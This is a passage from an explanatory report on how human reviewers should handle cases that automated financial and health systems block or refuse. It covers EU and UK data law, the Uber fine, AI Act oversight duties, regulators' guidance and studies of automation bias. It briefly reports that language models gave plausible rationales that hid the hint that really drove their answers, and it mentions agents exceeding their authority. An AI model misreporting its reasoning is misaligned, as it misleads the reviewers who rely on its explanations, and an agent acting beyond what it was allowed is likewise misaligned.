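For a refused borrower, such an explanation might be "With €4,000 less debt, you would have qualified." It also shows her which answer to change, as the reason for a blocked fund does, so the lender should verify any new figure she gives.

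In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to list the circumstances in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would remain. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) noted in May 2026 that the EU had not loosened its restrictions, and Mills & Reeve still described the original rule in November. Firms should therefore plan for the existing version.

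### When a failed check costs someone their income

The Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber is an example of Article 22 applying to an internal check. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites Article 22 and Article 13, which covers what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data. The case began with a complaint from 171 French drivers, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

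Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, such as needless detours that raised the fare, and suspended drivers it flagged. The authority found that the software also permanently deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings. Those drivers immediately lost their income from Uber. IO+ reports that Uber had not adequately told them that the decisions were automated, so they could not effectively contest the decisions.

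Uber has said it will appeal. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report, Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says that low ratings led to only 126 deactivations across Europe in 2021. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) dates the practices to between 2020 and 2022, whereas IO+ and Newsbeast date them from 2018. Uber told reporters that it stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022. The fine reflects one regulator's reading of Article 22, and a court may disagree.

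An advice firm's suitability check rarely has such an effect, because failing it doesn't change the client's situation, but a fraud check can. If the system froze the invented client's account because her answers looked as if someone else had dictated them, she might be unable to pay her rent. The freeze might protect her, but she would need a quick way to reach a person who could lift it.

### The UK's replacement rules

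The UK inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions. Mills & Reeve explain that organisations can rely on their legitimate interests, a legal basis the EU does not accept for these decisions.

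Stricter limits still apply to special category data, which includes health information. An advice firm can hold such data without meaning to collect it. If the invented client writes in a comment box that she needs the €30,000 for an operation, a system that uses the comment may be processing health data.

In return for the extra freedom, organisations must tell the people affected about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Mills & Reeve warn that the new rules would not necessarily have made Uber's process legal in the UK.

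The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is late in publishing its detailed guidance on AI and automated decisions. It consulted on a draft between 31 March and 29 May 2026 and expected to publish the final version that summer, but the guidance was still "forthcoming" in ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, so it will carry more weight than ordinary guidance.

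### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The UK Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. When organisations judge whether human involvement is meaningful, they must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

EU data protection authorities set out a similar test in 2018 guidelines. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. Routinely applying the software's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement.

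Suppose a lender's software proposes to refuse 300 applicants a month. One employee sees each applicant's name and score, spends 40 seconds on each case and has no power to approve the loan. The refusals are still automated decisions, even though the employee's name is on every file. If the employee could read the application, ask for a payslip and approve the loan, their involvement would probably be meaningful. Time also matters, because nobody can consider all the relevant data in 40 seconds.

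The human also has to be involved in the particular decision. A supervisor who examines refusal rates every month doesn't make any of the 300 decisions, so this work can't satisfy the test. A review after a complaint doesn't change how the lender made the original decision, although it may satisfy the person's right to contest it. If reviewers see only the cases that fail a check, software alone still decides the cases that pass.

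Job titles are a poor guide to whether a person is meaningfully involved in a decision. Mills describes five levels of autonomy, in which the human moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An observer who only monitors what the system has done will seldom be meaningfully involved. An approver might be, but not if approval means clicking through a list at the end of the day. In draft guidance that Dechert describes in the context of recruitment, the ICO asks businesses to assess the level of human involvement thoroughly and urges caution about letting tools make final decisions when they could just analyse the candidate's data.

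Escalation can therefore change a firm's legal position as well as the client's outcome. If a competent reviewer properly decides a case, Article 22 no longer applies to it, and the firm doesn't need one of the three exceptions. If a firm adds a reviewer only to avoid Article 22, without giving them time or authority, the decision is still automated.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act instead imposes duties that apply to a system as a whole. Articles 14 and 26 cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk.

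Article 14 mainly sets duties for the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output too readily.

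Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create certain serious risks, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial services law already imposes.

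Neither article generally requires a human to decide each case. Article 14 makes one exception, for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Legislators wrote no similar rule for refused loans.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, including many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

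Investment advice isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The listed financial uses are assessing people's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The list also includes decisions about eligibility for public benefits. A system that recommends funds to the invented client therefore falls outside Articles 14 and 26 unless it also does something on the list, such as deciding whether she can borrow money to invest.

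This gap is surprising, since bad investment advice can cost someone more than a refused credit card. It probably exists mainly because investment advice already has its own rules. Under MiFID II's detailed rules, a firm that automates its advice remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment, but it can meet that responsibility with software that works, without having a human assess each client.

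### What financial regulators require and what they suggest

Regulators' reports mix binding rules with advice about good practice. FINRA (2025), the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, states that its 2026 oversight report creates no new legal or regulatory requirements, and that firms need not adopt practices in it that go beyond existing rules.

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. FINRA's rules apply to generative AI (AI that produces text and other content) as they do to any other technology. If a firm uses a language model to check suitability, the model could become part of the supervisory system, and FINRA says the firm's procedures "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. The wording is mild, but a firm would find it hard to defend its system as reasonably designed if nobody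 had measured how many bad recommendations the system let through.

FINRA includes human review of a model's outputs, with regular checks for errors or bias, among the things that firms "may want to consider". For AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little direction, its concerns include acting without human approval and exceeding the user's intended authority. It suggests that firms think about where a human should oversee an agent and how to limit what the agent can do. A firm could comply without having a person approve every recommendation if its supervision was otherwise adequate.

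The UK's regulator, the FCA, takes a similar position. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervisory work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the examples create no new requirements. One finding is that firms using AI safely and responsibly generally have clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers.

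| Regulator | Binding | Suggested |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA | A reasonably designed supervisory system under Rule 3110 | Human review of model outputs, and deciding where people should oversee agents |
| FCA | The Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and rules on senior managers' accountability | Clear escalation triggers, and meaningful oversight of AI |

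The FCA's examples are useful, though not binding. In one, a firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag customers who might need a human adviser, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. The firm can update this written trigger when staff notice a new sign. Other firms installed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, these firms had no clear route for escalating them or challenging decisions, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

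The FCA also warns firms against relying too much on a human to prevent poor outcomes. Hiring another reviewer won't stop the generator from repeating the same mistake. A firm that relies too much on human review should consider whether to change the AI model or how it uses it, according to Mondaq's (2026) commentary on the FCA's publication.

Firms that use AI agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations, according to a November reminder reported in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out.

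The FCA has also said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. This could eventually make some failed checks reportable. A routine block shouldn't count, because it means the check worked. If the check stopped working for a weekend and an employee happened to notice before 200 unsuitable recommendations went out, the firm would have a near-miss worth reporting.

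### Health insurers and the duty to review denials

The clearest examples of a duty to have a human decide are in US health coverage, where they apply to refusals rather than approvals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide coverage under Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. If a plan expects to deny care as not medically necessary, federal rules require a physician or another appropriate health professional to review the case before the plan issues the denial. The reviewer must have expertise in the relevant field of medicine.

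California has applied a similar rule to many health insurers since January 2025. Software may help process a request, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make that decision.

Suppose software assesses 1,000 treatment requests, approves 900 and finds that 100 don't meet the coverage criteria. These rules let the insurer release the 900 approvals immediately, but a clinician must review the other 100. Here a failed internal check directly triggers human review, because the request would otherwise be denied.

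Whether a rule targets wrong refusals or wrong approvals reflects who gains from the mistake. An insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses an operation, while the patient may suffer lasting harm. An investment firm usually earns money when it sells a product, so MiFID II bars firms from recommending unsuitable investments but has no equivalent rule for wrongly withholding suitable ones. Similarly, Utah's prescription pilot began with physicians reviewing renewals because an unsafe renewal could hurt the patient.

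Medicare Advantage patients can also appeal. If the plan denied care as not medically necessary, a physician who wasn't involved in the denial must reconsider it. If the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer outside the company, even if the patient doesn't ask.

### When the client never hears about the refusal

Suppose the invented client completes an online questionnaire and the check blocks every proposal. She sees a thank-you message saying that the firm will be in touch. Nobody contacts her, and the system doesn't notify her that it has stopped searching for a proposal.

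The firm has recommended nothing unsuitable, so it has kept to the central MiFID II rule. It may still have broken its contract or its general duty to act in her best interests, particularly if she paid for advice. Article 22 probably doesn't help her, because her loss is much less serious than a driver losing their income. If her money stays for a year in an account paying 1% while prices rise by 3%, it loses about €1,550 in buying power. The AI Act's oversight duties don't apply either, because investment advice isn't on its high-risk list.

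If she had applied for a loan, the same silence would be much riskier for the firm. An automatic refusal is a significant decision, so Article 22 prohibits it outside the three exceptions, whether or not she complains. The firm must also tell applicants that it makes automated decisions of this kind. She could hardly use her right to an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* if she didn't know about the decision. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require lenders to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

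The UK's new data protection rules also apply only to decisions with a significant effect, so they may not cover her request for advice. The Consumer Duty is a better basis for a complaint because it covers the support a firm gives its customers. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA wants consumers to understand what options remain if something goes wrong, and that it criticises inflexible automated journeys that create barriers for vulnerable people. These are observations rather than new rules, but a firm would struggle to show that leaving a client waiting indefinitely was good support. In the US, the firm could face criticism under FINRA's supervision rule if it did this to many customers, but the rule doesn't give them a right to speak to a person.

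Medicare Advantage has the most effective rule for decisions that don't arrive on time. If a plan fails to give a patient timely notice of its decision, that counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal. An advice firm could voluntarily adopt the same principle. If a client has received neither a recommendation nor a refusal within five working days, the system would record a refusal, tell her why and offer her a way to reach a reviewer.

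## What information the reviewer should receive

A reviewer who takes over the invented client's case knows only what the system passes on in the case file. The shortest case file might be an automatic message such as "Suitability failed. Client's risk tolerance 8/10, fund's average risk 4.7/10."

The message is accurate but would probably lead to a bad decision. One reviewer might see that the fund looks less risky than the client wants, conclude that the check had made a mistake, and release the €60,000 proposal. Another might look up the client's experience, find that she has never invested, and choose a less volatile fund with the same five-year lock-up. Either way, she would have €20,000 available when she needs €30,000. Neither reviewer could tell from the message that the problem was the lock-up.

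### The complete file for the invented client

Suppose the system blocked the proposal on 14 September 2026. A useful file would look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What must the reviewer decide, and by when? | Whether the firm can recommend anything for her savings, by 21 September |
| What did the system propose? | €60,000 in a fund that she can't sell for 60 months |
| Which check failed, and by how much? | The liquidity rule. She would be €10,000 short in March 2028, and the lock-up would end 42 months after that |
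| Which checks didn't run? | Capacity for loss, because her income, pension and debts are missing |
| Why does the case need a person? | She couldn't undo the purchase within a year |
| What has the system already tried? | No second proposal. It asked what she would do if €50,000 fell to €35,000 in a year, and she replied, "Sell before it got any worse" |
| What has the client heard? | That she has no recommendation yet and will get an answer by 21 September. She hasn't seen the fund's name or the amount |
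| What happens if nobody decides in time? | Her money stays in the deposit account, and the system sends her a refusal with the reason and a way to reach a reviewer |

A second table shows where each fact came from:

| Fact | Value | Source and date | Does the block depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | €80,000 | Bank statement, 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Planned expense | €30,000 in March 2028 | Her answer, 14 September 2026, with no document | Yes |
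| Lock-up | 60 months | Fund's product record, 3 August 2026 | Yes |
| Risk tolerance | 8 out of 10 | Her answer, 14 September 2026, which conflicts with her later reply | No |
| Experience | None | Her answer, 14 September 2026 | No |
| Income, pension and debts | Missing | None | No, but other recommendations may |

The reviewer can work out from these entries what would reverse the result. The proposal would pass if she had €90,000, if she needed only €20,000, or if the expense could wait until September 2031. The expense is the least well supported of the three facts behind the block because it rests on one typed answer, so a phone call about it is the best first step. Her risk rating also needs attention, but correcting it wouldn't remove this block.

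The proposal would also pass if the amount fell to €50,000, and a hurried reviewer may be tempted to make that change and close the case. The row on checks that didn't run is there to prevent this, because nobody knows yet whether the client could manage with all her spare money tied up for five years.

The system has to save most of these entries when it blocks the proposal, because it may not be able to reconstruct them later. If the fund company corrects the lock-up to 12 months on 16 September, the block will make no sense to a reviewer who opens the live record on the 17th. Jarmak makes the same point about software written by AI agents in large organisations, where reviewers lack the evidence they need unless the surrounding system records it. Without that evidence, a reviewer can look incompetent when the fault lies in the screen they were using.

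The file should begin with the decision the reviewer has to make, because people who don't know what they are supposed to decide tend to check everything. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many still tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A clear understanding of their role and tasks was one of four needs that emerged from the discussions.

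### Whether to show the AI's proposal first

The file contains two automated assessments. The generator rated the fund suitable for the client, and the checker rated it unsuitable. A reviewer who reads either assessment before thinking about the case may give it too much weight.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this on cases that an AI had passed to humans. They showed 198 online participants 80 photographs that the AI had been unsure about, taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, and asked whether each contained an animal. Depending on the photograph, participants saw no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both.

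Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the note and 58.4% when they saw no message. Guessing would give 50%. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note made people concentrate harder. Overall, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Without the note, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points.

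The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help only when the AI was right on more than 63% of the cases people saw (8.7 / (8.7 + 5.1)). Generators are unlikely to be right that often on blocked proposals. With the invented error rates used earlier for retries, only about 20% of proposals that fail on the first attempt are suitable. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other tasks or for experts, so the 63% is a rough guide at best.

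A system can also delay the AI's answer instead of hiding it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed results from 199 participants who were asked to look at a picture of a meal and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations and recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. The others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they decided before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, they had to click to see it, or they waited 30 seconds for it.

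| Help from the AI | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three delaying designs | 57% | 27% |

The delay prevented some of the damage from wrong suggestions without lowering overall accuracy, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the suggestion was wrong. Deciding before seeing the suggestion was not significantly better than clicking to see it or waiting for it, so the benefit may come from any pause in which people think for themselves. Participants who trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, which is a reason not to choose a screen layout based on reviewers' preferences.

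### How a recommendation can lower the standard of evidence

Reviewers' overall accuracy can stay the same while the kind of mistakes they make changes. Suppose two reviewers each assess 100 suitable and 100 unsuitable recommendations. The first approves 80 suitable and 20 unsuitable ones, while the second approves 90 suitable and 30 unsuitable ones. Both are right 160 times out of 200, but the second approves ten more unsuitable recommendations.

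Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which measures how well someone tells the two kinds of case apart and, separately, how much evidence they require before saying yes. The second measure is the criterion:

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of true cases the person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones they accept, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means the person requires less evidence to accept a case. The value of *c* is 0 for the first reviewer and −0.38 for the second.

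*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used this measure to compare two ways of presenting AI help. In the study, 290 people in the UK judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were false clues. A recommendation-driven design gave them the answer of an AI that was right 70% of the time. A hypothesis-driven design gave no answer but let them explore the evidence and its uncertainties.

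| Design | Change in *c*, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09, not statistically significant |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Every design with a recommendation made people more willing to say a theme was present, and the one with an explanation had the largest effect. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but the recommendation lowered their standard of evidence as much as other people's. The hypothesis-driven design took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation.

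The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and they were already very cautious, so a lower standard wasn't necessarily worse for them. It would be worse in an advice firm, where releasing an unsuitable five-year fund usually costs the client more than wrongly withholding a suitable one.

### The case for showing the AI's answer first

The best evidence on the other side is a randomised trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), in which 70 US physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases with a version of GPT-4. Physicians who could use the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who wrote their own assessment first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. The difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis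 and next steps.

That AI alone scored about the same as physicians using it, or slightly better, so following it early was usually a good idea. A generator whose proposal has just failed a check is different, and the results from Bondi and colleagues seem more relevant to blocked cases.

Deciding first has a drawback, because people become attached to their answers. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher studied veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer took no longer over each case, but they agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether or not it was right, and rated its advice as less useful. The AI can still influence people who decide first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI's estimate moved about halfway towards it from their own earlier assessment, and its influence was stronger under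 time pressure.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this attachment. A human and an AI assess the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second human who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. The researchers tested this method by recombining more than 41,000 existing decisions from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

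When the AI correctly contradicted people who received its advice, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. Using a second person does about 12 points worse when the AI is wrong, because humans tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases. It still improved results overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

A suitability check might well reach that figure even though the generator doesn't. With the same invented error rates, about 80% of first blocks are correct. A firm could therefore have one reviewer assess the case without seeing the check's verdict, and bring in a second reviewer only if the first disagrees with the check. Disagreement arose in about a third of Berger and colleagues' cases. At that rate, a firm with 120 failed cases a day and 12-minute reviews would need 40 extra reviews, or eight hours of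 work, each day. It would probably reserve the method for large or irreversible purchases.

A sensible order for ordinary cases is to give the reviewer the client's facts and a note that the system couldn't settle the case, ask for a brief view of what the firm could recommend, and then reveal the proposal and the failed check. Showing the proposal later loses little. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that once a system had automated the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the rest improved accuracy by a negligible amount. None of these experiments used financial reviewers or proposals that another program had already rejected, so a firm should treat this order as a starting point.

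The order of information should change when a case is urgent. If a patient takes warfarin, the doctor needs to see the warning about ibuprofen immediately. The warning describes a known interaction that the doctor can confirm, so there is less reason to worry that it will bias the doctor's judgment.

### Blank entries and the option to say "I don't know"

Withholding an AI's output still influences a reviewer who can see that something is missing. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 259 clinicians in nine US states who treated patients in written cases of acute respiratory failure. The AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together and need different treatments. For some clinicians, the system replaced every wrong prediction (and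 a few correct ones) with a message that the model deferred to them.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed more of the needed ones than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Every clinician in that group had confirmed beforehand that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

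Likewise, if the invented client's file shows that the fund passed on cost and failed on liquidity but contains nothing about capacity for loss, a reviewer may assume that her capacity for loss is fine. Recording that the check didn't run is better than leaving a gap, but the study suggests that a notice alone won't always be enough. The form should also require the reviewer to record a conclusion about her capacity for loss before closing the case.

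The reviewer must be able to conclude "not enough information to decide" and should consider that option before seeing the proposal. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people could decline to judge. In one comparison, they declined 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying people for correct answers raised the rate with AI advice to only 7%. The invented client's missing income is a good reason to decline, but a confidently worded proposal on the same screen could make a reviewer forget it.

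### When explanations help the reviewer

An explanation is useful if the reviewer can check it faster than they could redo the work. For example, a reviewer can check "€80,000 − €60,000 leaves €20,000, and she needs €30,000" against the bank statement and the questionnaire in seconds. An explanation such as "This fund suits an investor with an adventurous outlook" does not help, because it contains nothing the reviewer can check.

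Explanations that people can't easily check often make the AI more persuasive without making its users more accurate. In the meal experiment, people who received a suggestion and an explanation at once found the right ingredient for only 8% of the meals the AI got wrong. In Berger and colleagues' data, expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. Explained advice beat their tie-breaking method in just three of 16 comparisons, all of them about spotting fake hotel reviews. Without help, people were right 51.1% of the time on that task, so they had almost no judgment of their own for the explanations to undermine. A firm with reviewers that weak would benefit more from finding better ones than from adding explanations.

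A rationale that a language model writes for its own recommendation needs particular care, because the model generates it like any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. Nothing ensures that those words describe the computation that selected the fund. In a 2023 study of earlier models, Turpin and colleagues used test questions with hints that suggested a particular answer. The models often switched to that answer and gave plausible reasons for it, but almost never mentioned the hint.

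Unlike the model's rationale, a fixed rule's log records the calculation that caused the block. The case file should put the rule's inputs and result under one heading and the model's rationale under another that labels it as generated text. Changing the date of the client's expense and checking whether the proposal changes is a better test of whether the model used that date than reading its rationale.

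The list of facts behind each result also helps reviewers avoid counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know even though both draw on the same information. For example, if an expense date is mistyped, the generator, the checker and the reviewer could all agree because they rely on the same error.

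This also applies to AI-written second opinions. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but saw signs in the transcripts that the answer influenced it anyway. A firm that wants an independent opinion from a model should leave the reviewer's view out of the prompt.

### What clinical handovers add

Hospitals have a similar problem at every change of shift, when one doctor passes patients to another who has never met them. I-PASS is a standard structure for this handoff. It stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

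In a study published in 2014, Starmer and colleagues compared 10,740 admissions from before and after nine North American children's hospitals introduced I-PASS.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harms to patients per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Length of spoken handover per patient | 2.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harms by 30%, while handovers took about the same time. The reduction in errors was statistically significant at six of the nine hospitals. The study had no separate control group, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the improvement. The hospitals introduced training, observation with feedback and a campaign to change habits along with the structure, so nobody can tell from the totals how much the structure contributed.

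The invented client's file already covers most of the I-PASS elements, since it has a deadline, a summary and a decision to make. The main addition would be contingency plans, such as "If she can postpone the expense, get written confirmation and run the check again" and "If her pension covers her living costs, assess capacity for loss before considering any lock-up." A reviewer who phones her would then know what to ask.

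The final step, in which the receiver repeats the main points, is harder to copy because software can't easily tell whether a reviewer has understood. A simple substitute is a box where the reviewer writes one sentence explaining why the proposal failed. A colleague or a language model could then catch a misreading, such as "too risky for a beginner", before the client hears anything. Doctors can also ask each other questions during a handover, so the file should name someone who can answer questions about the fund or the rule.

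### Which personal details to include, and when

Giving the reviewer a fuller file exposes more of the client's private life. The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, so a firm can't justify showing a reviewer everything merely because it might be useful. Some details could also bias the reviewer's decision. A foreign name or an expensive address may lead the reviewer to make assumptions about what the client understands, and a colleague's note calling the client "difficult" may make the reviewer less inclined to ring her.

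Too little information is also risky. Someone reviewing an antibiotic recommendation who sees only the structured fields will miss a penicillin allergy that a colleague typed into the notes, just as the software did. Under data protection law, human involvement counts as meaningful only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data. The file therefore needs to make every relevant detail available, though not all at once.

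The firm can often replace a sensitive detail with the fact the reviewer needs. If the client wrote that she needs the €30,000 for an operation, the reviewer has to know that she can't postpone the expense, but not why. Similarly, a reviewer who knows when she will start living on her savings may not need her date of birth. But her profile doesn't yet show when that will be, so her age of 62 is the only sign that retirement may be close, and it should stay in the file until she tells the firm.

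Revealing the file in stages can serve both privacy and independent judgment:

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Savings, expense, experience, age, risk rating with her later reply, missing facts, and a note that the system couldn't settle the case | Whether there is enough information, and what the firm could recommend |
| 2 | The proposal, the failed rule and its margin, and the checks that didn't run | Whether this changes their view, and why |
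| 3, if needed | Name, phone number, documents and original comments | Why they opened these details, and what they found |

Her risk rating belongs in the first stage because a suitability assessment is incomplete without it, but it should always appear with her reply, since clients often change this answer when asked again. Her name and number can wait until the reviewer decides to call. Many reviewers will need to call, so the third stage should take one click and a short reason. If it required a manager's approval, reviewers would avoid it and make decisions with incomplete facts.

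Suspected fraud changes what the reviewer needs to see first. When a caller seems to be dictating the 74-year-old client's answers, the first screen should show her recent profile changes, the transcript and the phone number the firm already has for her. Her investment experience and the details of the proposed sale can wait until someone has spoken to her.

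## How well human reviewers catch errors

A good case file gives the reviewer the facts, but the invented client benefits only if the reviewer makes a better decision than the software would have made alone. The argument for sending her case to a person has four premises:

1. The reviewer knows, or can find out, something relevant that the system doesn't know.
2. The reviewer reaches an independent view instead of adopting an automated one.
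3. The reviewer is more accurate than the check on the cases that fail it.
4. The reviewer has the time and authority to act.

All four conditions have to hold. A reviewer may learn from a phone call that the client's pension covers her living costs, but this won't help the client if the firm never lets reviewers change an outcome.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies. He found that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he argues that the evidence suggests they can't. The policies can then do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because it expects a human to catch the mistakes, and when the human misses one, the agency and the vendor can both avoid responsibility.

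Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have a say. The burden of proof belongs with the agency, and an advice firm could voluntarily accept the same burden. Reviewers can succeed, though, and some of the best evidence for this comes from a public agency.

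### What reviewers know that the system doesn't

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which hotline reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores for some reports. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the correct scores, worked out later, with the workers' decisions.

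The workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even where disregarding it required a supervisor's approval. They could also judge the risk from the caller's account and the family's records, which they could look up themselves.

This is strong evidence because the workers were professionals doing their normal job, and nobody had planned the errors. However, it shows only that they resisted wrong scores more often than right ones, not that they caught every wrong score. The errors may also have been unusually easy to notice. Anyone who opens the records can see that a very high score is strange for a family with no history of problems, but a mistyped date in the invented client's profile looks like any other date.

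Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, set out a useful way to think about what a human adds. An algorithm makes its prediction from recorded facts *X*, such as age and criminal history:

algorithm's prediction = *f*(*X*)

A judge's prediction has two further inputs:

judge's prediction = *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*)

*U* stands for relevant facts that the algorithm doesn't have, such as an expression of remorse. *ε* is noise, which includes the defendant's manner in court and the judge's tiredness. A judge improves on the algorithm only if the benefit of *U* outweighs the damage from *ε* and from mistakes in how the judge combines the facts.

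The size of the invented client's pension belongs to *U*, and her confident voice on the phone is probably noise. A reviewer who only rereads the file has no *U* beyond general experience of similar clients, so the first premise is much stronger when the reviewer calls the client, asks for a document or consults someone who knows the fund.

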